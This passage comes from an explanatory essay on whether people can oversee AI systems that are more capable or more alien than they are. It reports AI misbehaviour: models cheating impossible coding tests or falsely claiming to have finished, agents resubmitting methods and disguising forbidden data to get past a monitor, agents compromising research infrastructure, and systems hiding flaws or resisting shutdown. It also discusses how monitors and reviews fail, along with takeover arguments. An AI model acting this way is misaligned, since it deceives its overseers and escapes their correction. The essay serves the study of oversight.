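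Most of the errors that Bowkis and colleagues report from recent models are familiar. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Students and contractors also cheat and exaggerate, so reviewers know to look for both. Bowkis and colleagues consider many such errors fairly easy to catch now, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

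### A toy model of missed errors

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An evaluator catches an error if it is within their skill, so that they would recognise it if they looked straight at it, and if it is also of a kind they look for. Let $s$ be the share of errors within their skill and $k$ the share that are of a kind they look for. If the two are unrelated, then

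$$\text{share of errors caught} = s \times k$$

A capability lead lowers $s$, and alienness lowers $k$. When both are 0.9, the evaluator catches 81 of 100 errors. Lowering either to 0.5 cuts this to 45, so the obstacles are equally bad by this count, but the evaluator misses different errors in each case.

| Out of 100 errors | More capable system ($s$ = 0.5, $k$ = 0.9) | More alien system ($s$ = 0.9, $k$ = 0.5) |
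|---|---|---|
| Caught | 45 | 45 |
| Missed: within the evaluator's skill, but of a kind they do not look for | 5 | 45 |
| Missed: of a kind they look for, but beyond their skill | 45 | 5 |
| Missed for both reasons | 5 | 5 |

Experience helps evaluators catch errors that they could recognise but do not look for. A reviewer who has seen a file name give away the purpose of a test will check file names from then on. If the evaluator of the alien system learns to look for every kind of error, they catch 90 in 100 instead of 45. The evaluator of the more capable system improves only from 45 to 50 by learning the same thing, because most of the errors they miss are beyond their skill. Reading many arguments they cannot follow does little to help them follow the next one. Help from other AI systems might raise $s$, for instance by breaking a difficult argument into easier steps.

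Suppose developers train the system on the evaluator's verdicts, and this removes exactly the errors the evaluator catches. In both cases 45 errors disappear, 55 remain, and the evaluator finds nothing wrong with the new version. The evaluator would also find nothing wrong if both shares had started at 0.9 and only 19 errors remained. The evaluator therefore cannot tell from the clean result how many errors are left, or whether they go undetected because of a capability lead or alienness.

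The evaluator also can't learn about new kinds of error from the verdicts, because every error they caught was of a kind they already looked for. They can learn about other kinds only by other means, such as when a program crashes or an outsider reports a flaw. If they learn about every kind, they can catch 45 of the alien system's remaining 55 errors, but only five of the more capable system's. An alien system is easier to oversee in the long run only if the evaluator learns about its hidden errors before they cause serious harm.

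Real training would be less tidy. It might also remove some errors that resemble the ones people caught, or introduce new ones.

### Why a capability lead may be worse

If an alien system became steadily more capable without becoming any stranger, then while it was still weak, people could test it as often as they liked, keep it away from anything it could damage, and learn from its failures. Researchers found the blind spot in the Go program KataGo under such conditions, and the harm was limited to some lost games.

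In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith makes a similar point about evolution. He thinks determined testing of early humans could have shown quite clearly, long before condoms existed, that natural selection had not made them want descendants above all else.

Carlsmith adds the condition that the humans were not scheming to hide what they wanted. To hide what it wants, an AI system has to recognise a test and work out what the testers hope to see. A weak alien system may be unable to do either. As the capability gap grows, alien systems may become able to do both, which can make the tests that would have revealed their alienness unreliable.

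A capability lead can also take away the chance to recover from a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues observe that scientists have often been wrong for a long time without lasting harm. Physicists, for example, gave up the idea of the luminiferous aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Such correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. With advanced AI, people might rely on a mistaken safety assessment and deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. They could then withdraw a weak system, but perhaps not one much more capable than they were.

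More capable systems can also go wrong in more ways. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training, perhaps to keep an aim that its developers want to remove. Only a sufficiently advanced model could do this. As capability grows, evaluators have to test for more kinds of bad behaviour, and each becomes harder to identify. In the toy model, this would lower $k$ as well as $s$, even though the system had become no more alien.

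### When the users are the aliens

In the comments on *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, a 2013 post by Wei Dai about whether an AI system could be trusted with open philosophical questions, he and fellow AI safety researcher Christiano compared the obstacles by imagining humans in the AI's position. Christiano had proposed designs in which an AI system tries to give answers that a human overseer would rate highly. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could test such a system safely. He thought a person in the AI's position could predict the overseer's ratings by asking what they themselves would think, but an AI system without a human-like mind would have to build a detailed model of the overseer from scratch, which he thought would take superhuman ability.

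If Wei Dai is right, an AI with an alien mind has to be more capable than one that thinks like its users to be equally good at guessing what they want.

Christiano asked him to imagine that he was the AI and that the overseer was a superintelligent alien with very different values and philosophical views. Christiano thought a person in this position could serve the alien's values nearly as well as their own, even without fully understanding its philosophy. They could avoid anything the alien would find terrible, gather resources, and make sure the alien stayed safe and kept control of them.

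Wei Dai agreed that he would probably behave this way while he was no more intelligent than the aliens. But if they came to trust him and raised his abilities above their own, he thought he could cause a disaster. As his understanding of the aliens improved, he might decide to serve them more efficiently by using the resources directly, and be wrong about some fine point of their values. He might also exploit a design flaw to subvert the system. The aliens could infer little from his good behaviour before the upgrade about how safe he would be afterwards.

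In this story, Wei Dai is equally alien to his users before and after the upgrade, and the danger comes when he gains a lead. This supports the view that the lead is the worse obstacle. However, the first disaster depends on both obstacles, since he would be less likely to misunderstand his users' values if he shared them.

Christiano replied that what matters is whether Wei Dai could notice a flaw slightly before he could exploit it. A less clever version of Wei Dai, or one with less time to think, might foresee the problem and explain it to the aliens. Wei Dai could also improve the aliens' safeguards before improving himself. Christiano concluded that the aliens would only ever have to control someone very slightly smarter than the designer of their safeguards. He could not recall a flaw that nobody could have noticed in advance, but admitted that this was not much reassurance.

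Christiano also thought the misunderstanding was avoidable. If Wei Dai could foresee that he might be wrong about the aliens' values, he could choose a more cautious plan and justify it by explaining the risk. He could also ask the aliens a modest number of questions about the trade-offs they cared about most, which would take little effort compared with carrying out the plan.

Wei Dai remained very reluctant to give such a system superhuman abilities, since many flaws might not appear until it was smarter. He saw almost no reason to do so except time pressure. For example, if other aliens had similar AI systems, each might prefer the aggressive policy even though all would be better off if nobody had built one. Christiano agreed that without time pressure the safest course would involve no AI at all.

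Christiano's reply relies on the weaker versions reporting the flaws they find. His thought experiment assumes that the person playing the AI is trying to earn the aliens' approval and so has a reason to warn them. A system with other aims might conceal a flaw until it was capable enough to exploit it. The reply also requires capability to increase in small steps. If the aliens raised the person's abilities far above their own in a single step, no slightly less capable version would exist to warn them.

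### Why alienness may be worse

The opposite conclusion becomes more plausible if the lead is already enormous and only the alienness varies. An interactive proof works however large the lead is, but only if both sides understand the question in exactly the same way. The games in which oversight failed more often as the Elo gap grew tested only a few methods. Better methods might cope with a larger gap, but they would not help an evaluator who does not know what a claim means.

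Many scalable oversight methods divide a difficult question into smaller ones that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of these will still be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts may disagree about the answers, although most existing proposals assume that a single person can judge each smaller question correctly. Dividing the question still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but alien concepts can make them just as hard.

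For example, suppose AI researchers discover a quantity inside neural networks, which they call Q, and report that a new model is safe because its Q is low. Q doesn't correspond to anything in ordinary language. If a reviewer asks them to divide their argument into smaller claims, those claims are about Q's causes, its effects and how to measure it. The reviewer can check the arithmetic in all of them without learning why low Q should make a model safe.

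The reviewer could instead treat Q as a black box and look at its record. Suppose none of the last 200 models with low Q misbehaved. By a standard statistical rule, this is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, if the new model resembles the old ones. The reviewer may be unable to tell whether it does, because they do not know what Q is. People often rely on things they do not understand, but usually where they can see the results and survive a failure.

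Alien concepts could also affect the standards people use to judge later work. Bowkis and colleagues note that people currently design measures such as the performance gap recovered, and AI agents try to improve the scores. In time, agents may design the measures as well. A flaw in an agent's measure would then affect all later research that used it, even if that research was otherwise sound.

Greater capability might partly make up for alienness. A superintelligence could probably understand human concepts very well, and might find a way to explain Q that no human researcher would think of. But the reviewer would have to trust its translation. As with the imaginary vault, they might not be able to tell an accurate explanation from one that merely satisfied them.

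Alienness is also harder to imitate in an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods by giving non-experts work that only experts can judge. Researchers could then find out how far a method closes the gap, since the experts know the right answers. This is a convenient stand-in for a capability lead. But the experts are human, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a correct judgement needs concepts that no person has.

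### Are alien motives fatal?

The dispute so far concerns what a system knows and how it errs. Alien motives raise the further question of what it would do if people could no longer stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that the result would be fatal. Carlsmith reconstructs their central argument in steps:

1. Anything like current training methods will leave AI systems with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high ratings in training.
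2. The world that such a system would most want is one that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligence with these drives would be able to take over the world and create what it most wanted.
4. Therefore, if people build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and create a world that is basically worthless to them.

In his November 2025 reply, Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but not certain. He sees the argument as a version of an older worry that a superintelligence's values would have to be exactly right. He accepts this worry for what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, a system that people trust to shape the whole future without human correction, even if its values are nearly human.

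But Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build corrigible systems, which accept correction and shutdown. He observes that the usual argument for expecting a takeover applies even to a system with perfect values, because power would help it achieve them. On this view, strange drives mainly affect what a system does after taking over. A system's refusal to seize power, together with limits on its opportunities to do so, might prevent the takeover.

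Carlsmith argues that this refusal does not have to rest on exactly human concepts. He compares a system that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The two concepts differ in some strange cases, but the second system will not necessarily lie in the cases that matter. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about whether an unusual statement is a lie and still be trustworthy.

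He contrasts recognising pictures of cats with producing the most cat-like picture possible. A rough idea of a cat may be enough to recognise one, but a search for the most cat-like picture can magnify any error in that idea. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier is wrong about one picture in 1,000. It will usually be right about a new picture, but if a program searches a million pictures for the one with the highest cat score, about 1,000 of them will be misclassified, and the winner may well be one of those. Carlsmith hopes that a corrigible system would use its concept of rogue behaviour as a filter, as an honest person rules out lying and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds.

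A capable system may still search for a way through the filter. If it pursues a long-term goal but refuses to lie, it may find a route to power that involves no lies. This is a serious problem when a system has many routes to choose from, and Carlsmith acknowledges that it would also affect a system with ideal human standards of honesty. The refusal must also be strong enough that the system doesn't decide a particular lie is worth telling, but not so strong that the system becomes too cautious to be useful.

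Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one of a system's many preferences to be impossible to satisfy fully, so the system will always have some use for more resources. Carlsmith replies that having some use for power is not enough to make a system try to seize it, because the attempt might fail or conflict with the system's other motives. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the system.

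Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Carlsmith about how different a superintelligence's situations would be from those in its training. In online material that staff at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) assembled for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would constantly face radically different situations because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith considers this possible but not inevitable, because developers might increase a system's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom.

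He adds that nobody has argued in detail for what he calls the fragility of corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that a change in how a system makes decisions, too slight to affect its behaviour in tests, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. As of November 2025, he had also seen no especially worrying example of an AI system going rogue in pursuit of a distinctly alien goal. When systems deceived people or resisted shutdown, they mostly seemed to be pursuing recognisable aims, such as finishing the task.

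Carlsmith makes a good case that alien motives alone are not enough to doom oversight, but the case is strongest for systems only modestly more capable than people. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, because people can still limit their options and judge their work. His plan begins by checking accurately whether a system follows instructions in situations where it could do no serious harm, and that check would be unreliable if the system were far more capable than people. He still calls alien AI systems "extremely scary" and wants to use earlier systems to help avoid ever having to rely on a superintelligence with alien drives.

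Capability is central to both positions. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence could take over easily depends on it, and Carlsmith is less optimistic about systems that are close to being able to do so. Alienness still matters because it makes a system's behaviour in new situations harder to predict.

### Where the two obstacles merge

Better concepts can be part of what makes one mind more capable than another. A ten-year-old cannot check a tax adviser's work, partly because the child reasons less well and partly because the child does not know what depreciation is. To the child, the adviser's human concepts are as unfamiliar as alien ones would be. The child can learn them in time, but no one knows whether adults could learn a superintelligence's concepts.

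If they could not, the test of the matching human expert would stop working. A person who matched a superintelligence would need its concepts, and would then find its work no stranger than their own. By that test, the whole difficulty would come from the capability lead. But we could equally say that such a person no longer thought like a human, and that the difficulty came from alienness. Either way, the real evaluator could not check the work.

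The toy model's results also change if the obstacles are connected. With both $s$ and $k$ at 0.5, an evaluator catches 25 errors in 100 if skill and familiarity are unrelated, but 50 if the 50 errors beyond their skill are exactly the 50 they do not look for. In the second case, though, learning what to look for no longer helps, because they could not recognise any of the remaining errors.

For systems closer to human ability, evaluators can often tell the obstacles apart by studying errors that a review missed. If they see an error as soon as someone points to it, they were not looking for the right thing and can add that kind of error to their checks. If they still cannot see it after a careful explanation, they need better tools for following the work, or a less capable system whose work they can follow.

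## Do people still improve results once machines are better?

People can keep improving a machine's results for a while after it overtakes them. In chess that period seems to have ended in the 2010s, at least at ordinary tournament speeds. In experiments on other tasks, people working with an AI system usually do better than people working alone, but when the system is better at the task than the person, the two together usually do worse than the system alone. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the quality of the work. There is far less evidence on the separate question of whether people can keep control of a system that no longer needs their help.

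### Teams of people and computers in chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. The next year Kasparov launched "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer during the game. In the first match, in León, Spain, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The machines had largely cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

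Freestyle chess let each team use any programs it liked. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight large online tournaments between 2005 and 2008, in which each side had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move. Two amateurs with three computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machines could matter more than a strong player or a faster computer.

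Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tested whether such teams played better than chess engines, as the programs are known, did alone. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he had a newer engine, Stockfish 4, analyse the games. He recorded how often each team or engine chose Stockfish's favourite move, and how much worse its moves were than that favourite on average:

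$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v_i^{\text{best}} - v_i^{\text{played}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is Stockfish's valuation of a move, measured in pawns. If the best move is worth 0.5 and the player chooses one worth 0.3, the error is 0.2. Regan left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. He also calculated a version that gives less weight to errors in lopsided positions, where players tend to be less precise.

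He compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have filled about half the top places in a ranking. When he ranked performances by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. When he ranked them by either version of the average error, freestyle teams took slightly less than half the top places. One series of long matches between engines accounted for most of the engines' strong results in the error rankings.

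The teams' advantage therefore depends on the measure. A team that consulted several engines may have favored moves that most engines rate highly, which would make its moves match Stockfish's more often without necessarily winning it more games. Stockfish also spent at most about 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. Regan thinks it can still rank performances, just as a net can show which of two ponds has more particles even if most slip through. He used Rybka 3 in an earlier version of the study but switched to Stockfish because many of the teams had played with older versions of Rybka.

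In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen described how people had helped chess engines play better. A person could steer the engine towards promising lines, decide when to stop its search, or prepare a trap for the opponent's engine. They could also notice where two engines disagreed and have both analyse the position further. Cowen thought that better engines made most of these contributions harder. Players had once known, for example, that Deep Blue misjudged blocked pawns and that another engine, Fritz, was better in endgames. As such weaknesses disappeared, players had less information for deciding which engine to trust.

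Whether people helped also depended on how much time they had. Members of a computer chess forum that Cowen cited suspected that people no longer helped at 90 minutes per game, although the best teams had beaten engines at that speed in about 2008. They thought people did help when they had a day for each move. In games lasting a minute or less, people had added nothing for some time. Cowen warned that skilled people in other jobs might also go quite suddenly from helping to adding nothing, or to doing harm.

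Choosing between engines had been the freestyle player's most durable contribution, but programs have since taken over that job too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes work by Tom Zahavy and colleagues, who combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero that had learned different styles of play. If one approach got stuck, the program switched to another. The combination outperformed AlphaZero alone, both in play and on puzzles meant to baffle chess programs. Zahavy's team did not test whether a person could have chosen better than the program.

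### What correspondence chess can and cannot show

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, a recent world champion, says he contributes long-term planning, which he thinks engines do badly. In one game of the final, he spent 38 moves manoeuvring his opponent into advancing a single pawn. An engine that looks 30 moves ahead would not reach that pawn advance, so it would have no basis for starting the plan. Other players say they find mistakes in published opening analysis or choose which lines the engine should examine deeply.

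These claims are plausible, but the results provide little evidence either way. Edwards did not win the game with the 38-move plan. He reportedly drew all his games in the final except two, which he won because one opponent entered the wrong move and another withdrew.

When nearly every game is a draw, a person's real contribution is very hard to see. A player whose planning turned two draws in every hundred into wins, and who never lost, would score 51%. That is an Elo advantage of only seven points, and the player would win no games in 72% of 16-game tournaments. A player who just copied the engine would have almost the same record. The draws may mean that people add nothing, or that both sides are so close to perfect play that nobody could add much.

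A fair test would play the best human-computer teams many times against an unaided engine with the same hardware and the same number of days. Even if the teams clearly won, the test would not show how much extra computing power the engine would need to match the person's contribution. The fact that people still play is weak evidence that they improve results, since they may play for enjoyment, and anyone can do as well as the engine by copying its moves.

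### When combining people and AI makes results worse

The largest early review of other tasks points the same way as chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks such as classifying images or spotting fake reviews. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, which the researchers expressed as Hedges' $g$:

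$$g \approx \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with a small correction for small samples. This puts results measured in different units on one scale. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average $g$ of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average of −0.23.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI system, the two together did better than either alone ($g$ = 0.46). When the AI system was better, the two together did worse than the AI system alone ($g$ = −0.54). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined score in the second case would be at about the 29th percentile of the AI system's own scores.

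Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, in which people saw an AI system's prediction before deciding. The last column of the table is a separate calculation of how often the person, the AI system or both would be right if their errors were unrelated, which is the best anyone choosing between their answers could do.

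| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Either one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

When judging hotel reviews, people would sometimes have been right where the AI system was wrong. But they could not tell when, and they lost more by overruling its correct predictions than they gained by correcting its mistakes. An evaluator who notices different errors than the system does, as people did with image classifiers, has the same difficulty knowing when to overrule it.

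In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Other arrangements might work better. Experiments in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small average gain, but there were too few to rule out chance. The only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance also showed a small average gain that could have been chance. Explanations of the AI system's answers made no significant difference overall.

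Explanations may help people who can learn from experience. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the review. Most experiments did not tell participants whether their decisions had turned out to be right. Explanations were associated with better results than either partner achieved alone in experiments that gave this feedback, and with worse results in those that did not. The researchers call the evidence tentative because no experiment had directly varied both explanations and feedback. If they are right, people need feedback to learn when to trust a machine, and it is often unavailable for work beyond every human expert.

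The 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI, such as classifiers that make a single prediction. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. As of October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Results were better in experiments where the person and the AI divided the work, but the researchers warn that these experiments may differ from the rest in other ways.

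AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new review. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another family check more. That model would miss any error that both models tend to make. The review included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably under-represented.

Both reviews also set a slightly unfair standard, because they pick the better solo performer after seeing the results. If people and AI are equally good and chance moves each group's average by about 0.2 standard deviations, the higher average will be about 0.11 standard deviations too high, so an equally good combination will appear slightly worse. This bias is too small to explain the losses where AI was clearly better.

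### Doctors with and without AI

Some medical trials have compared doctors, AI, and doctors using AI on the same cases. In one, published by Ethan Goh and colleagues in 2024, 50 American doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many of the doctors with access to GPT-4 could have gotten a better answer from it but did not, perhaps because they treated it as a search engine or trusted their first impression.

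A second trial from the same group, published in 2025, asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients once the diagnosis was no longer the main problem. This time, access to GPT-4 raised scores by about 6.5 percentage points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone, so the doctors added little to what the model could do without them. Both trials used a model that is now old. They also used written cases, so they could not show whether a doctor at the bedside would have noticed something the description left out.

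In a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system instead sorted the scans by risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the others. In results published in 2025, this approach found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than having two radiologists read every scan. The final results, published in January 2026, showed slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial shows that AI helps radiologists, but it had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it didn't measure how much radiologists still improve the AI system's results.

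### AI systems that do alignment research

Human researchers now face a similar comparison in AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the results.

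Each method's score on a test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. The researchers combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 40% of the gap on each of three tests would score 40% overall, while one that closed 80%, 40% and none would score zero. Agents therefore could not succeed by fixing one test and neglecting another. The rules disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, however well it scored.

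For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents. They also acknowledge that stronger researchers with more time and better incentives might have done better.

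A second test addresses the question that freestyle chess raised more directly. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas and told the agents to try the idea faithfully before improving or abandoning it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. But all the agents had read papers by human researchers, so the experiment shows only that choosing their starting point for them produced no measurable improvement.

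People had contributed more before the agents began. They decided which behaviours mattered and chose tests that measured them. They kept one test hidden from the agents and set up an automated monitor to read the agents' code. The team later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Some agents tried to get forbidden training data past the monitor by disguising it. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

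In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The audit covered only the ten known behaviours. The agents would have no score to improve for a kind of failure that nobody has thought to test, which the researchers list as one of the main limits of their approach.

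### How much research do the companies' systems do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company rates tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human involved). "Leads" is level 4, at which Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above. At level 3, Claude does large pieces of a task under close direction. None of the measured work is at level 5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

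The scale measures who does the work, not whether the person is still useful. The rating would be level 4 whether the supervisor corrected a serious mistake once a day or approved everything without reading it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports how often people intervened in tasks that researchers gave to agents. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are probably the ones where human judgement matters most. Still, the company concluded that agents need a lot of human steering, especially on complex work.

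The need for human help is shrinking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work, and agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of their computing power.

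Both companies measured themselves using methods they had recently devised, and both have an interest in how the results look. There has been little outside checking. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, studied Anthropic between August and October and estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI help with research. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. But Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR considered most useful out of the public version, so readers have to trust METR on much of this.

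As agents take on more work, the remaining human steps hold everything up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up only part of a process. If a share $r$ of the time goes on human review and AI makes everything else $k$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

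$$\frac{1}{r + (1-r)/k}$$

If review takes a fifth of a process's time and everything else becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if everything else took no time, the process would be only five times faster. To speed it up further, a company has to shorten the review, whether or not the reviewers are still catching mistakes.

### Better results are not the same as control

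A reviewer can make the average result worse and still be worth having. Suppose an AI system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer catches half of them but wrongly overrules 20 good decisions, so mistakes rise from 10 to 25. This would count as a loss in an experiment like those Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

Now suppose one of the system's 10 mistakes would give an attacker the company's passwords, doing 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Without the reviewer, the nine ordinary mistakes and the leak would do 109 units of harm in total. If the reviewer has an even chance of catching each mistake, the expected harm falls to 74.5 units, including 20 from the good decisions they overrule. The reviewer makes the company safer even though they lower the quality of the typical decision. This depends on the system not trying to cause the leak, because a system that was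 trying could wait for a case the reviewer was likely to miss.

People can also exercise control without improving any output. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used to train models, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused some training for two weeks. Measures of how well agents complete tasks would not reflect the staff's contribution here. The staff's control was also incomplete. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, their use of chips in the training it tracked fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of that computing power to other models.

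Chess offers no guidance on whether people can control superhuman AI, because a chess engine cannot stop its user from switching it off. A person who adds nothing to an engine's moves can still decide whether it plays at all. The fact that people improve machines' work less as machines get better does not establish that human contributions to control would become worthless too, though some people argue that they would if the machines' lead were large enough.

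People now do little of the routine monitoring of Anthropic's agents, according to the company's figures. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. People's control therefore depends mainly on how well they designed the monitors, and the number of blocked actions does not show how many the monitors should have blocked.

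### How well do people review agents' work?

When people do review agents, they often do it badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. Agents repeatedly ask users for permission to continue, and after many requests people approve them without much attention.

The research that Mitchell and colleagues review suggests that people cope by using shortcuts. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts save time and often work, but an agent can depart from its plan and a test can miss a fault. Programmers also become less familiar with code they did not write, which makes even simple faults harder to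 find.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are for the rare emergency in which they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that training AI agents on approvals from tired reviewers can reward the agents for writing summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking.

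Their paper is a position paper with no new experiments. Its evidence comes partly from programmers' own accounts of boredom and inattention and partly from early studies of other uses of AI, so it cannot show how many more errors a tired reviewer of agents misses. People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and the user has to keep track of a long plan while the agent carries it out.

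Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take regular breaks, and sometimes do the work without AI to stay in practice. Users may resist these measures, since early evidence suggests people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. Organisations can also limit approval requests to the actions that need human judgement, and have software check the rest.

The most useful proposed way to measure reviewers' performance is to plant known errors in agents' work and count how many they catch. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Repeating the test at the end of a long shift, or after a year of working with agents, would show whether the reviewer is getting worse. But people can only plant errors they can think of and recognize as errors, so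 a reviewer could pass every test and still miss the errors that only a more capable system would make.

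## Does a large enough lead make human input to control irrelevant?

A large enough lead would probably leave people unable to restrain a hostile AI system on their own. That lead alone would not make their judgement useless to a cooperative system, which could be far more capable than people and still be wrong about what they want. People might still end up approving decisions they cannot assess. The argument that human input becomes irrelevant combines these three problems.

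### The argument in steps

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The statistician I. J. Good later suggested, as Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recalls, that a superhuman machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Unlike Turing, Good had people relying on the machine to tell them how to control it.

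A crude version of the irrelevance argument appears among the statements collected in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). It holds that people could not understand a superintelligence, because it would be smarter than they are, and therefore could not control it. This does not follow, since farmers control crops without understanding plant genetics. A better version has five steps:

1. People can influence an AI system in three ways. They can tell it something it does not know, force it to act differently, or make a decision that it respects.
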